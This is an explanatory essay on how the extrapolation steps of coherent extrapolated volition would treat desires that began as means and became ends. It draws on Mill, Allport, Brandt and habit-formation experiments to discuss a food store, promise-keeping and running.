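# How the steps of coherent extrapolated volition treat acquired desires

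## The four extrapolation steps and the desires they act on

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a procedure for working out what people want when their own requests are a poor guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they were better informed, had thought longer and had changed in certain other ways. It would then act where those wishes agreed, instead of following a list of good things drawn up by Yudkowsky. Philosophers had applied similar ideas to individuals for decades. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a reference entry on the moral theory behind the proposal, places that theory closest to the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman (adjusting principles and judgements until they fit one another), the ideal-advisor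 theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism.

Desires that began as means to something else are an awkward case for any extrapolation procedure. People save because money buys things, and some keep saving when there is nothing left they want to buy. This may be a mistake that better information would correct, or it may now be part of who they are. Anyone who carries out or judges an extrapolation will need a view on this, because much of what adults care about seems to have begun the same way.

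### A decision and a volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision (what he chooses or asks for now) is box A, while his volition (what he would want after extrapolation) is box B.

Yudkowsky gives four objections to simply handing Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and he will look back and wish he had picked the other box. He would have asked for box B had he known the diamond was there. And he wanted the box with the diamond in it, not box A as such. All four objections apply in this example, which is why it feels easy, but in other cases some can apply without the others. Someone who wants a full larder out of long habit, and gets one, is not disappointed and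 has no regrets, even if the larder no longer serves a purpose. Whether they would still ask for it if they knew more is a separate question.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from Fred's present mind to his volition a "dynamic", and warns that the label guarantees nothing. The same label could also describe a process Fred would presumably object to, such as imagining him replaced by a potted plant and decoding the waving of the leaves.

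### The four steps

Yudkowsky states the proposal in one long sentence, which he offers as poetry. CEV is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Each clause describes an extrapolation step, an imagined change to a person. In the rest of the sentence, Yudkowsky proposes acting on the results where different people's wishes converge and support each other, and letting people's own wishes govern how the extrapolation runs.

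In the diamond case, knowing more means working out what Fred would ask for if he had the missing fact. For thinking faster, which also covers thinking smarter, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, that person would see and prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. In both examples only the means change, since Fred still wants the diamond and the climber still wants the banana. Neither example shows how more knowledge or thought would affect a goal.

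The wish to be a different person involves second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would repudiate the wish to kill and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

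The "growing up together" step includes people's dealings with one another, both because people predictably have them, so an accurate model must include them, and because social life helps to make people nicer. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person one would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. The extrapolated people might still judge some influences not worth including, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

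When asked how this could be done, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each mind and a set of "upgrades" to it: inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. These are helpful because one can at least imagine applying them to a particular person with a particular desire. But they do not quite match the four steps. None of them turns anyone into the person they wish to be, and Yudkowsky does not specify who the person spends the fifty years with. Fred's hatred suggests that the missing upgrade is to reduce a feeling the person disowns and see which desires weaken with it.

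Yudkowsky also does not specify an order for the four steps. The order of evaluation may matter, because whichever step or question comes first shapes the later ones. The extrapolation is path-dependent if the same changes, made in a different order, lead the same person to a different result. One can also run the steps again on their own output, and a result that further rounds do not change is a steady state.

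The list has changed since 2004. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky last revised in August 2023, gives three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and more reflectivity. Reflectivity is mostly self-knowledge. For example, someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of the goodness of their heart, changes their mind after seeing a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes in a printout of their own emotions. Yudkowsky adds greater self-control "to some degree", but concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

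Knowing exactly what one is like is narrower than the older step of being what one would like to be, since a person could have that self-knowledge without getting any closer to who they want to be. The individual list also leaves out growing up together, which could change the result for desires that concern other people, such as the desire to keep one's word. The 2004 sentence is more demanding, and anyone who follows it has to address all four steps.

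### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also gives three rough measures of an extrapolation, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated result is, or how much it varies between possible runs. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, your volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself. For example, you would not want a banana if you were given one, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you were not.

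Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Fred would agree to box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, so the distance is short. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance, where a result becomes obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person can't understand the result at all, which is worse than finding it outrageous.

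These measures limit what one may do with a result. Where spread and muddle grow too large, a newly built AI should stop and leave the problem pending rather than guess. Yudkowsky allows only short distances when people extrapolate one another. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives "for their own good". By this standard, one should not tell a neighbour that she does not really want her full larder unless she would readily agree.

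### Derived and free-standing desires

Fred's desire for box A is a derived desire, because he has it only as long as he believes the box will bring him something else he wants. A free-standing desire would remain even if the person believed its object led to nothing else they wanted. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* calls derived desires "instrumental" and free-standing ones "terminal", and gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His desire that she live does not depend in this way on what her survival would lead to.

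The essay sets the difference out in a small model of a decision. A utility function U gives each outcome O a number. A probability function gives the chance of each outcome if one takes action A. The expected utility of the action is the sum, over all outcomes, of

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving her penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it, so I give her the drug. Penicillin isn't in the utility function. All of its value comes from its effect on her probability of survival. If I came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would lose that value, but my utility function would stay the same.

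The same arithmetic applies to a store of food. Suppose that getting through the winter fed counts 1 and going hungry counts 0, and that in a bad year the chance of being fed is 0.95 with a store and 0.6 without. The store is then worth 0.35. If the shops become so reliable that both chances are 1, the store is worth nothing, and a person with a merely derived desire for it should stop keeping one. But suppose someone also values having the store for itself, by an amount s. This person gets 1 + s with the store and 1 without it, so the store is still worth s however reliable the shops become. When a derived desire becomes free-standing, its object in effect moves from the probabilities into the utility function. Yudkowsky's model takes the utility function as given, so it can describe the person before and after this change but not the change itself.

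The two kinds of desire are harder to separate in real people. English uses "want" for both, and Yudkowsky doubts that the brain keeps them cleanly apart. A desire can also be of both kinds at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. By the definition above, his desire is free-standing, because it would survive, perhaps a little weaker, if he discovered that he sleeps soundly regardless. Telling which kind of desire a living person has requires separate tests.

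### How a means becomes an end

An acquired desire here means one that arose because its object served some other end. Many acquired desires always depend on that end. For example, someone who wants their car keys in their pocket for a trip stops wanting them there if the trip is cancelled. Other acquired desires become independent of the original end, and there are at least two accounts of how.

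John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), explained acquired desires by association. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But it accompanies so many satisfactions that possessing it becomes a pleasure in itself. The desire to have money can then exceed the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires it once served weaken. Mill thought the same of power, fame and virtue, which people at first want only because it leads to pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain. He thought life would be poor without such desires, and objected to them only where they do more harm than good to the general happiness.

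Mill also maintained that people desire nothing except happiness, and he reconciled the two claims by calling money, once desired for itself, a part of happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism*, called the contradiction "naked and glaring". His objection weakens Mill's theory of value much more than his psychology, since one can accept that misers come to want money for itself while denying that everybody wants only pleasure. But the dispute does show that sorting desires can be difficult, because if the miser hoards for the sake of a pleasant feeling, the hoard seems to be a means after all. Mill would reply that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact, so the pleasure is not a further end and the desire counts as free-standing.

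Reward-based learning is a modern counterpart of association, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws its account of it from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. The child comes to want her presence as an end in itself, whether or not it has noticed that she is useful. If Schroeder is right, such a desire can form without any belief about means and ends, so correcting a belief might not remove it.

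The American psychologist Gordon Allport went further. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves without the old satisfactions, so that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may later become a wealthy banker with no need of a sailor's wage, yet crave the sea more than ever. On Allport's view, it is a mistake to look for an earlier motive that still sustains the craving.

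Allport's bankers and misers are illustrations, picked because they fit his theory. The animal studies he cites are firmer evidence, but they show only that behaviour can continue after its original cause is gone. Rats that had learnt a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. W. C. Olson put collodion, a sticky film, on rats' ears to set off cleaning movements. A month after the start, the rats were still cleaning far more than usual, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Olson's experiment did not test whether the rats wanted clean ears for their own sake.

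The same gap exists in people. Mill distinguished desire from habit and observed that we may keep willing out of habit what we no longer desire for itself. Allport met the same point in an objection that William McDougall had raised. McDougall had asked why, if means turn into motives, thoroughly practised skills like walking and dressing do not acquire a driving force of their own. Allport agreed that perfected skills seldom drive anyone, and attributed the force to skills still being learned and to interests that nobody ever completes, such as science or love.

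The two accounts therefore disagree about how long an acquired desire should last. For Mill, it lasts as long as having the thing pleases the person or lacking it hurts, while for Allport it lasts as long as there is something left to strive for. A person who carries on only out of routine may meet neither condition, in which case the old behaviour continues without a desire for an extrapolation to preserve.

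### Three test desires

Three ordinary desires make useful tests, because their original purposes have fared so differently.

A woman keeps a full store of food, a habit she began in years of scarcity, when an empty shelf meant hunger. The shops have been reliable for decades, but a gap on the shelf still bothers her. Her original reason for storing food no longer applies, though a bad enough year could bring it back. She resembles Allport's miser, who learnt thrift in dire necessity and grew more miserly after the necessity had passed.

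A man learnt to keep his promises as a child because adults punished him when he did not, which is almost exactly Mill's "protection from pain". Nobody punishes him now, but he keeps his word even when no one would find out. The first purpose is gone for good, but keeping his promises also serves the people who rely on them, which he hardly thought about when he was six.

A second man runs every day. He started on a doctor's orders and disliked it, but now says he would run even if it did nothing for his health. Similarly, Allport describes a student who takes up a subject because the college requires it and ends up absorbed in it for life. Unlike the food store, the running still serves its original purpose, so the man's claim is hard to check because he has never had to choose between running and his health. The running may also be little more than a habit.

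Yudkowsky gives no rule for desires that began as means and are now held for their own sake. His closest example is Fred's plan to kill Steve. Fred presents his wish as a means of protecting people, but it comes from hatred. The woman with the food store, by contrast, wants for its own sake something she once wanted only as a means. Examining Fred's mind includes examining its history, but the history only reveals the hatred. His wish fails because he would disown it once the hatred had faded. By that standard, a desire to keep promises does not fail just because it began in fear of punishment.

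The other candidate is a question that Yudkowsky wants settled early: "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" One can ask the woman and both men this question, but it does not decide their cases, because each of them might answer differently after learning something, after a year's thought, or in different company. Instead, one has to ask whether each of the three desires would survive, change or disappear at each step. Much depends on whether the person still has the desire because of its old purpose, since there is no reason for a desire that depends entirely on its purpose to survive once the person learns that the purpose is gone.

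## Testing whether a desire still depends on its purpose

Two people can keep equally full pantries for different reasons, and an extrapolation step may leave one still wanting a full pantry and the other indifferent. So before applying any step, one has to find out what each person's desire now depends on.

### Four conditions

The woman with the food store could be in any of four conditions.

Her desire may still be derived, in which case she would happily let the shelves empty if she became certain that she would never need the store. Or restocking may be a mere habit, something she does every Saturday without any desire behind it, and she would not mind if something stopped her. If the desire is free-standing, full shelves matter to her just as much when she thinks they protect her from nothing. If it is mixed, she wants the store partly in case of a bad year and partly for itself, and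 becoming certain that she would never need it would weaken the desire without ending it.

Strictly speaking, a mixed desire is free-standing too, like the wish of the father who would also lose sleep if his child did badly. It needs its own label because a step can change one part of it and leave the other alone. Mixed desires are probably the most common, since few of the things people learn to want as means ever become completely useless. Automatic behaviour does not show that a desire has gone, since the runner may put on his shoes out of habit and still want to run.

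### Asking what the person would want

The easiest test is to ask people whether they would still want something if it no longer did what they first wanted it for. The woman could be asked to suppose that the shops will never run out, and the runner that running does nothing for his health. An answer of "no" suggests a derived desire, "just as much" a free-standing one, and "yes, but less" a mixed one. Someone who doesn't care either way may only have a habit.

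In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky recommends such dilemmas for finding out where a value comes from, but warns that they are full of pitfalls. One is stopping too early, as when someone wants to ban guns to reduce crime and takes a moment to notice that they want less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. A "yes" therefore rules out only the purpose that the question mentioned. The man who keeps his promises would say that he'd keep them even if nobody could punish him, but he may be doing it for the people who rely on him. A better question is whether he would keep a promise to someone who has since died, if nobody else knew about it and breaking it would hurt no one.

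The question also has to remove the old purpose without adding a new harm. Yudkowsky would not save his imaginary sister if her survival caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but this doesn't mean he values her life only as a means to something else. A man who would stop running if it ruined his knees has not shown that he runs only for his health. To test that, he should imagine that running has no effect on his health.

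Even a well-worded question can get a misleading answer. Yudkowsky doubts that we store the whole history of how our values arose, and if he is right, any account of them is partly a reconstruction. People may also not accept the supposition. The woman may say that she would want a full store of food even if the shops never failed, because she doesn't believe in shops that never fail. Her fear of hunger then still shapes her answer, and a derived desire looks free-standing. Or she may be embarrassed to want full shelves for no reason, and mention a bad winter to sound sensible.

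Some evidence suggests that people judge their own routines poorly. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, cite diary studies in which people's stated intentions only weakly predicted whether they would do things they had already done many times. The feeling of acting automatically is also an unreliable guide to whether someone is acting from habit. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), repetition made people report more automatic behaviour but did not make them respond more habitually.

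### Making the end worthless

Researchers can't question rats, so they developed a behavioural test called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and then give it another chance to act. They deliver no rewards in this last stage, because the animal could then learn that its action now produces something bad. Its behaviour must therefore depend on what it already knows.

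The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic experiments in the early 1980s. In 1981 they trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. Then, away from the lever, they gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods, which is usually done by making the animal sick after it eats. The rats pressed significantly less if the aversion was to the food they had worked for than if it was to the free one. They evidently knew which food the lever produced and pressed it as a means of getting that food, so how much they pressed depended on how much they still wanted it.

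In 1982, Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500 before he devalued the food. The rats with less training cut back, while those with more pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually turns an action done for its outcome into a habit, which the surroundings trigger regardless of what the outcome is worth.

Nobody concluded that the overtrained rats had come to love pressing levers, but the test could not have ruled this out, because it detects only whether the behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. Rats may also keep pressing because they have not discovered that the food is now worth less to them. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were less hungry. The change in hunger made no detectable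 difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state.

Overtraining also makes behavior habitual under fewer conditions than the textbook account suggests. De Wit and colleagues mention that rats that can choose between responses during training remain sensitive to the outcome even after a lot of practice. Most human desires develop among many alternatives, so years of repetition haven't necessarily turned them into habits.

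### The same test in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published the first report of the overtraining effect in humans. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

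De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such habits in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. The last two closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| People | What they learnt to do | How the outcome lost its value | Shorter and longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
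| 43 | Press a key to win coins | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | People ate as much as they wanted of one snack | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training makes people less flexible. In the shock experiment, responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist still at risk. In the popcorn experiment, pressing for the unwanted snack fell, if anything, more after longer training. It dropped by 1.65 presses a second in people trained for three days and by 1.1 in those trained for one.

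In all five experiments, people still made some responses for worthless outcomes, especially for snacks. These responses could be habit, but the amount of training did not affect them. At least some of them look like confusion about the task. At the end of the popcorn experiment, the experimenters told people to respond only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, people responded about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other, even though they had to react quickly.

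Three days may also be too short for a habit to form, whereas the runner and the woman with the food store have had years. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

### What the leftover responses are

Researchers disagree about how to explain the people who carry on. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories and again found no effect of longer training. But most people in both groups had barely adjusted their behaviour, so the researchers proposed that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit.

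A simpler explanation is that these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it while they were full and could save it for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues tested this in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) by replacing the food with money. They trained 107 students to earn gold bars and diamonds, for either one day or three, and then told them that one of the two would now cost them money. Longer training again made no difference to how much people adjusted. This time 71 of the 107 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the others changed it somewhat.

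The people who adjusted least tended to be those who still rated the devalued reward as more pleasant. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked on a person and how much their behaviour changed was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.20 when they reanalysed Pool and colleagues' data. Both correlations are modest, so lingering desire for the reward can't explain all of the persistence. But more of the longer-trained students (40 of 52) than of the shorter-trained ones (31 of 55) adjusted clearly, which is a bigger problem for the proposal that habits form in a day.

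Turning a reward into a loss is a good way to look for habits, but it can miss a free-standing desire because the loss may outweigh it. A student who had come to enjoy collecting gold for its own sake would also have stopped once each bar cost money. Asking the runner about his ruined knees is the same mistake.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward the same but changed the action's effect, so that responding prevented the reward. This is closer to asking someone to suppose that an object no longer serves its purpose, although here too the action became harmful, not just useless. In three preregistered experiments, they found no sign of habit after overtraining.

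Extensive practice does make people more likely to repeat an old response when they have to hurry. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learnt which of four keys went with each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the pictures. When people had little time to respond, the heavily trained group pressed the old key more often than the other group did, but the difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

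Hurrying people seems to expose their habits only in some situations. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave people 1,440 training trials over six days and then between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. Time pressure brought out old responses when people had to switch to a different one, but it did not have the same effect when they had to hold back because the outcome had lost its value. The second situation is the one that matters for a desire whose purpose has gone.

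*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) reports the result most like ordinary life. In the study, 133 people played a phone game in which they could dig for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Some were told on the third day, and others on the tenth, that the warehouse was full, so further digging would earn nothing that day, though each visit still had a small cost. According to the researchers' statistical model, visits fell by about 88% among people told on the third day and by 72% to 77% among those told on the tenth.

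So a week's extra practice did make people less responsive, though most of their behaviour still depended on the money. Individual players are much harder to judge. Gera and colleagues' score for individual flexibility averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Players also had to open the game at least five times a day to stay in the study, and Gera and colleagues suspect that some paid for useless visits to meet this requirement. An observer who knew only about the gold would have taken those visits for habit.

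### What to look for besides persistence

Someone who carries on after the end has become worthless may therefore have a free-standing desire, but they may also be acting from habit, be confused, still want the end a little, or have a second purpose the observer has missed. The experiments provide evidence mainly about habit, and none tested whether anyone had come to want key-pressing for its own sake.

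Changing the surroundings helps separate a desire from a habit. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, their habit no longer predicted how much they ate. The place seems to have triggered the eating. A person who wants something will usually go to some trouble for it in a new place. If the runner gets up early on holiday and finds a path along the beach, he wants to run. If he doesn't run for two weeks and never misses it, the running at home was probably routine.

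But a man who runs for his health would also look for a running path on holiday. Looking for one shows that he wants to run, but not why, so we still have to ask whether he would want to run if it did nothing for his health.

Outcome devaluation is hardly possible for the woman, because nothing reasonable would make her stop minding hunger. The test can only weaken the connection between hunger and her store of food. Suppose she spends a winter with her daughter, who lives above a grocer's shop. If she relaxes about the cupboards there within a few weeks, her desire was probably mostly derived. If she starts filling them, she either wants full cupboards for their own sake or doesn't trust the grocer, and it is worth asking her which.

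### The blue box

A more basic objection to this sorting is that people may not know which of their desires are derived. An online discussion of CEV considered a variant of Yudkowsky's diamond example, in which someone values a blue box because they think it contains a diamond. One participant said that such a person really values the diamond. Another replied that by this reasoning they don't value the diamond either, but perhaps the wealth it would bring or the things that wealth would buy. Once we stop judging what people value by what they trade for, it becomes hard to say what they value.

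A more radical argument in the discussion was that humans don't know which of their values are free-standing and which are derived, and that the question may not even make sense in general. The people in the example may never have heard of the diamond. They might value blue boxes because their ancestors could always exchange one for food at a jeweller's.

This is a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their own desires, but a weaker reason to give up the distinction. The exchange for food explains why these people like blue boxes, but they have no beliefs about jewellers, so learning that the last jeweller had closed would not change what they expect from a box. If they would still want boxes while believing that boxes lead to nothing else, their desire is free-standing, whatever use their ancestors had for it. There would be a strong reason to give up the distinction only if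 there were no stable answer to what they would want, for example if the answer changed with every rewording of the question.

The discussion also includes the reply that extrapolation is meant to do exactly this, by untangling people's values from one another and building a coherent system out of them, "if possible". That may be enough for a machine with a detailed model of someone's mind, which could change one belief in the model and see which desires disappear. It is less helpful to a human judge, who needs at least a rough idea of what kind of desire this is before working out what a step would do to it. A sensible compromise is to classify the desire provisionally and revise the classification if a later step gives a reason to. If the tests can't decide between two conditions, the judge can work through the steps for both. If the results differ, the final answer should include that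 difference as part of the spread.

### A simple model of a mixed desire

It is easier to keep track of a mixed desire with numbers. The following formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities:

strength = b × v + a

Here b is the believed chance that the object serves its end, v is the weight of that end, and a is the free-standing part of the desire. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80% chance that her store will one day keep her from going hungry, so b = 0.8. On an arbitrary scale, avoiding hunger has weight v = 5, and wanting full shelves for their own sake adds a = 3. The strength of her desire is then 0.8 × 5 + 3 = 7, of which 4 is derived and 3 is free-standing.

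If a were 0, her desire would be purely derived. If b × v were 0 and a were still 3, it would be purely free-standing. If she restocked the shelves merely out of habit, both parts would be 0, so the formula can describe what she wants without predicting everything she does.

Asking her to suppose that the store no longer serves its purpose is meant to set b to 0, while outcome devaluation is meant to set v to 0. Either test, if it worked perfectly, would leave a strength of 3. But suppose she can't really imagine shops that never fail, and b falls only to 0.4. Her desire then has a strength of 0.4 × 5 + 3 = 5, and anyone who treated all of that as free-standing would overestimate the free-standing part by 2. An incomplete devaluation causes the same error by leaving v above 0, as may have happened with the people who were saving their snacks for later.

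A desire with several purposes needs a separate b × v term for each. For the man who keeps his promises, the term for avoiding punishment is now 0, but the term for the people who rely on him is not. The formula also treats its parts as independent, which they may not be. On Mill's account of money, for example, a could rise as v fell. The woman's values of 0.8, 5 and 3 therefore describe her only as she is now, before any extrapolation step.

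## The effect of knowing more

The woman with the food store could learn whether the store is still likely to save her from hunger, what it is like to own a full store or live without one, or how she came to want it. Facts about hunger bear directly on the derived part of her desire. It is less clear whether any of these facts would change the free-standing part.

### Whether the store still protects her

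The woman's desire had a strength of 7 when she saw an 80% chance that her store would one day save her from hunger. Suppose she learns that the shops in her town have many suppliers and several weeks of stock, and she lowers her estimate to 5%. The strength of her desire becomes 0.05 × 5 + 3 = 3.25. The derived part has fallen from 4 to 0.25, but the free-standing part is still 3. If her desire had been purely derived, almost none of it would be left, and she would probably let the shelves empty.

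A good adviser treats a client in much the same way. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines an investor who wants to make money and therefore wants shares in a company called Megamotors, whose stock is about to crash. A sensible adviser would correct her belief about the shares and leave her goal alone. Hubin also imagines a woman who has so often had a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason. Telling her that the water is off would not remove this desire. In Hubin's view, whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to the person's present beliefs and other desires, not on what originally caused it.

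Better information can also strengthen an acquired desire. The woman might discover that all her town's food arrives by one road, which floods. If that raised the chance to 95%, the strength of her desire would rise to 7.75. She might also find a new use for the store, such as feeding the elderly couple next door when snow blocks the street. The extrapolation therefore has to include all the relevant facts, not just those showing that the old purpose has gone.

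This arithmetic assumes that the free-standing part of her desire stays at 3 whatever she believes about hunger. That part may weaken if Mill was right that such a desire lasts only as long as having the thing pleases her. Some of her pleasure in full shelves may come from feeling safe, and that pleasure could fade over the months after she learns that she was safe all along. A judge should therefore treat 3.25 as the strength of her desire just after she learns the facts.

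### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts could also change what people want for its own sake. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed replacing talk about what is good with talk about what people would want once facts and logic had influenced their desires as much as possible. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt applied this only to intrinsic desires, which are roughly the same as free-standing ones.

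Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though no therapist offers it. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Brandt ruled out evaluative language, rewards and punishments, the prestige of whoever supplies the information, and artificial relaxation, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. He called a desire irrational if it would not survive the procedure. He called every other desire rational, meaning only that it is not irrational to have it.

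When she is neither hungry nor worried, the woman might picture the lorries arriving at the shops. She would recall that the shops' shelves stayed full through the last hard winter, and how many out-of-date tins she threw away in the spring. She would do this repeatedly for weeks, without anyone telling her that her store is silly or sensible, and then see whether a gap on her shelf still bothered her.

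Free-standing desires do not depend on beliefs that facts could correct, but Brandt thought knowing more could still change them because people learn most of them by association. In his summary of a later essay, which Fehige and Wessels (1998) printed in *Preferences*, he wrote that people want a kind of event more if it has accompanied pleasant events. He exempted bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, which depend on body chemistry.

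If association created a desire, unlearning might weaken it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes the three forms of unlearning that Brandt relied on. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing that used to accompany the desired thing. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops accompanying the desired thing, until the desired thing no longer attracts. In discrimination, people remind themselves how the thing they like differs from similar things. Discrimination matters most to Brandt's argument, and people can do it just by thinking.

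Brandt expected his procedure to expose four main kinds of mistaken desire, which Piper illustrates as follows.

| Source of the mistake | Example | What the person overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Wanting to be a stockbroker to satisfy one's parents' wish for one's financial security | The parents care more about whether their child is happy |
| Advertising or cultural bias in place of experience | Disliking a low-prestige job one has never done | The job may be satisfying in practice |
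| An untypical case | Expecting every dog to bite after one dog did | Most dogs do not bite |
| Severe early deprivation | A drive to get rich after a poor childhood | The poverty is over |

Brandt's 1998 summary gives a longer list that adds temporary moods and urges, unpleasant facts the person has overlooked, and teachers' suggestions. It no longer lists deprivation separately. But the woman would still be a good candidate for Brandt's procedure, because she learnt to want full shelves in years that turned out to be untypical.

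Brandt (1980) gives an example similar to hers in *Is Ethics a Science?*. Some parents are very affectionate when their child gets good school reports and cold when the child brings home Cs. The child grows up valuing achievement. Brandt argues that this value is a mistake because it rests on the false assumption that achievement keeps one from being unloved.

Brandt's verdict is convincing, but perhaps only because this desire for achievement doesn't seem to be held for its own sake. He says that such people value achievement because they think it wins them affection. Their desire derives from that belief, so correcting the belief removes it in the ordinary way. It would be harder to say what is wrong with someone who knows that achievement doesn't win love and wants to achieve anyway.

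The child also may not have made a mistake, since good reports did bring affection in that house. None of the three test desires began with a false belief either. An empty shelf did mean hunger when the woman began her store, adults did punish the man for breaking his promises, and the runner's doctor was presumably right about his health. At most, the woman and the man with the promises kept a belief after it stopped being true.

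### Desires that reflection does not weaken

Piper doubts that desires born of deprivation would disappear once people reflected on the origins of those desires. Someone who wants a wealthy life and remembers growing up poor may want wealth even more, as "reason for self-congratulation". Or the desire may be so embedded in the person's character that nothing can remove it. The woman might likewise remember the hungry years and feel proud that her shelves have never been empty since.

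Brandt could accept all of this, because his test is whether the desire survives reflection. If reflection strengthens the wish for wealth, the wish is rational in his sense. But then an origin in deprivation is only a reason to examine a desire, and a judge cannot exclude the woman's food store just because it began in scarcity.

A more awkward problem is that almost any learned desire might look irrational. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk because they were given it in infancy while being cared for. Reminding oneself that milk and care are different things ought to weaken the craving. But Brandt noticed that the same could be true of a liking for Christmas carols, or of affection for one's mother. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it.

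Piper replies that this isn't a real distinction, because we merely conceive of what would "actually" happen under imagined conditions. Piper seems to dismiss the distinction too quickly. A cup could conceivably break if it fell on a carpet, but most cups would not. Similarly, reflecting on infant feeding could conceivably end a woman's love for her mother, but it very probably wouldn't. Piper's point that we would have to wait and see which desires fade is more convincing. An extrapolation is supposed to predict which ones would, but a human judge who has only a theory of conditioning should not be confident about the answer.

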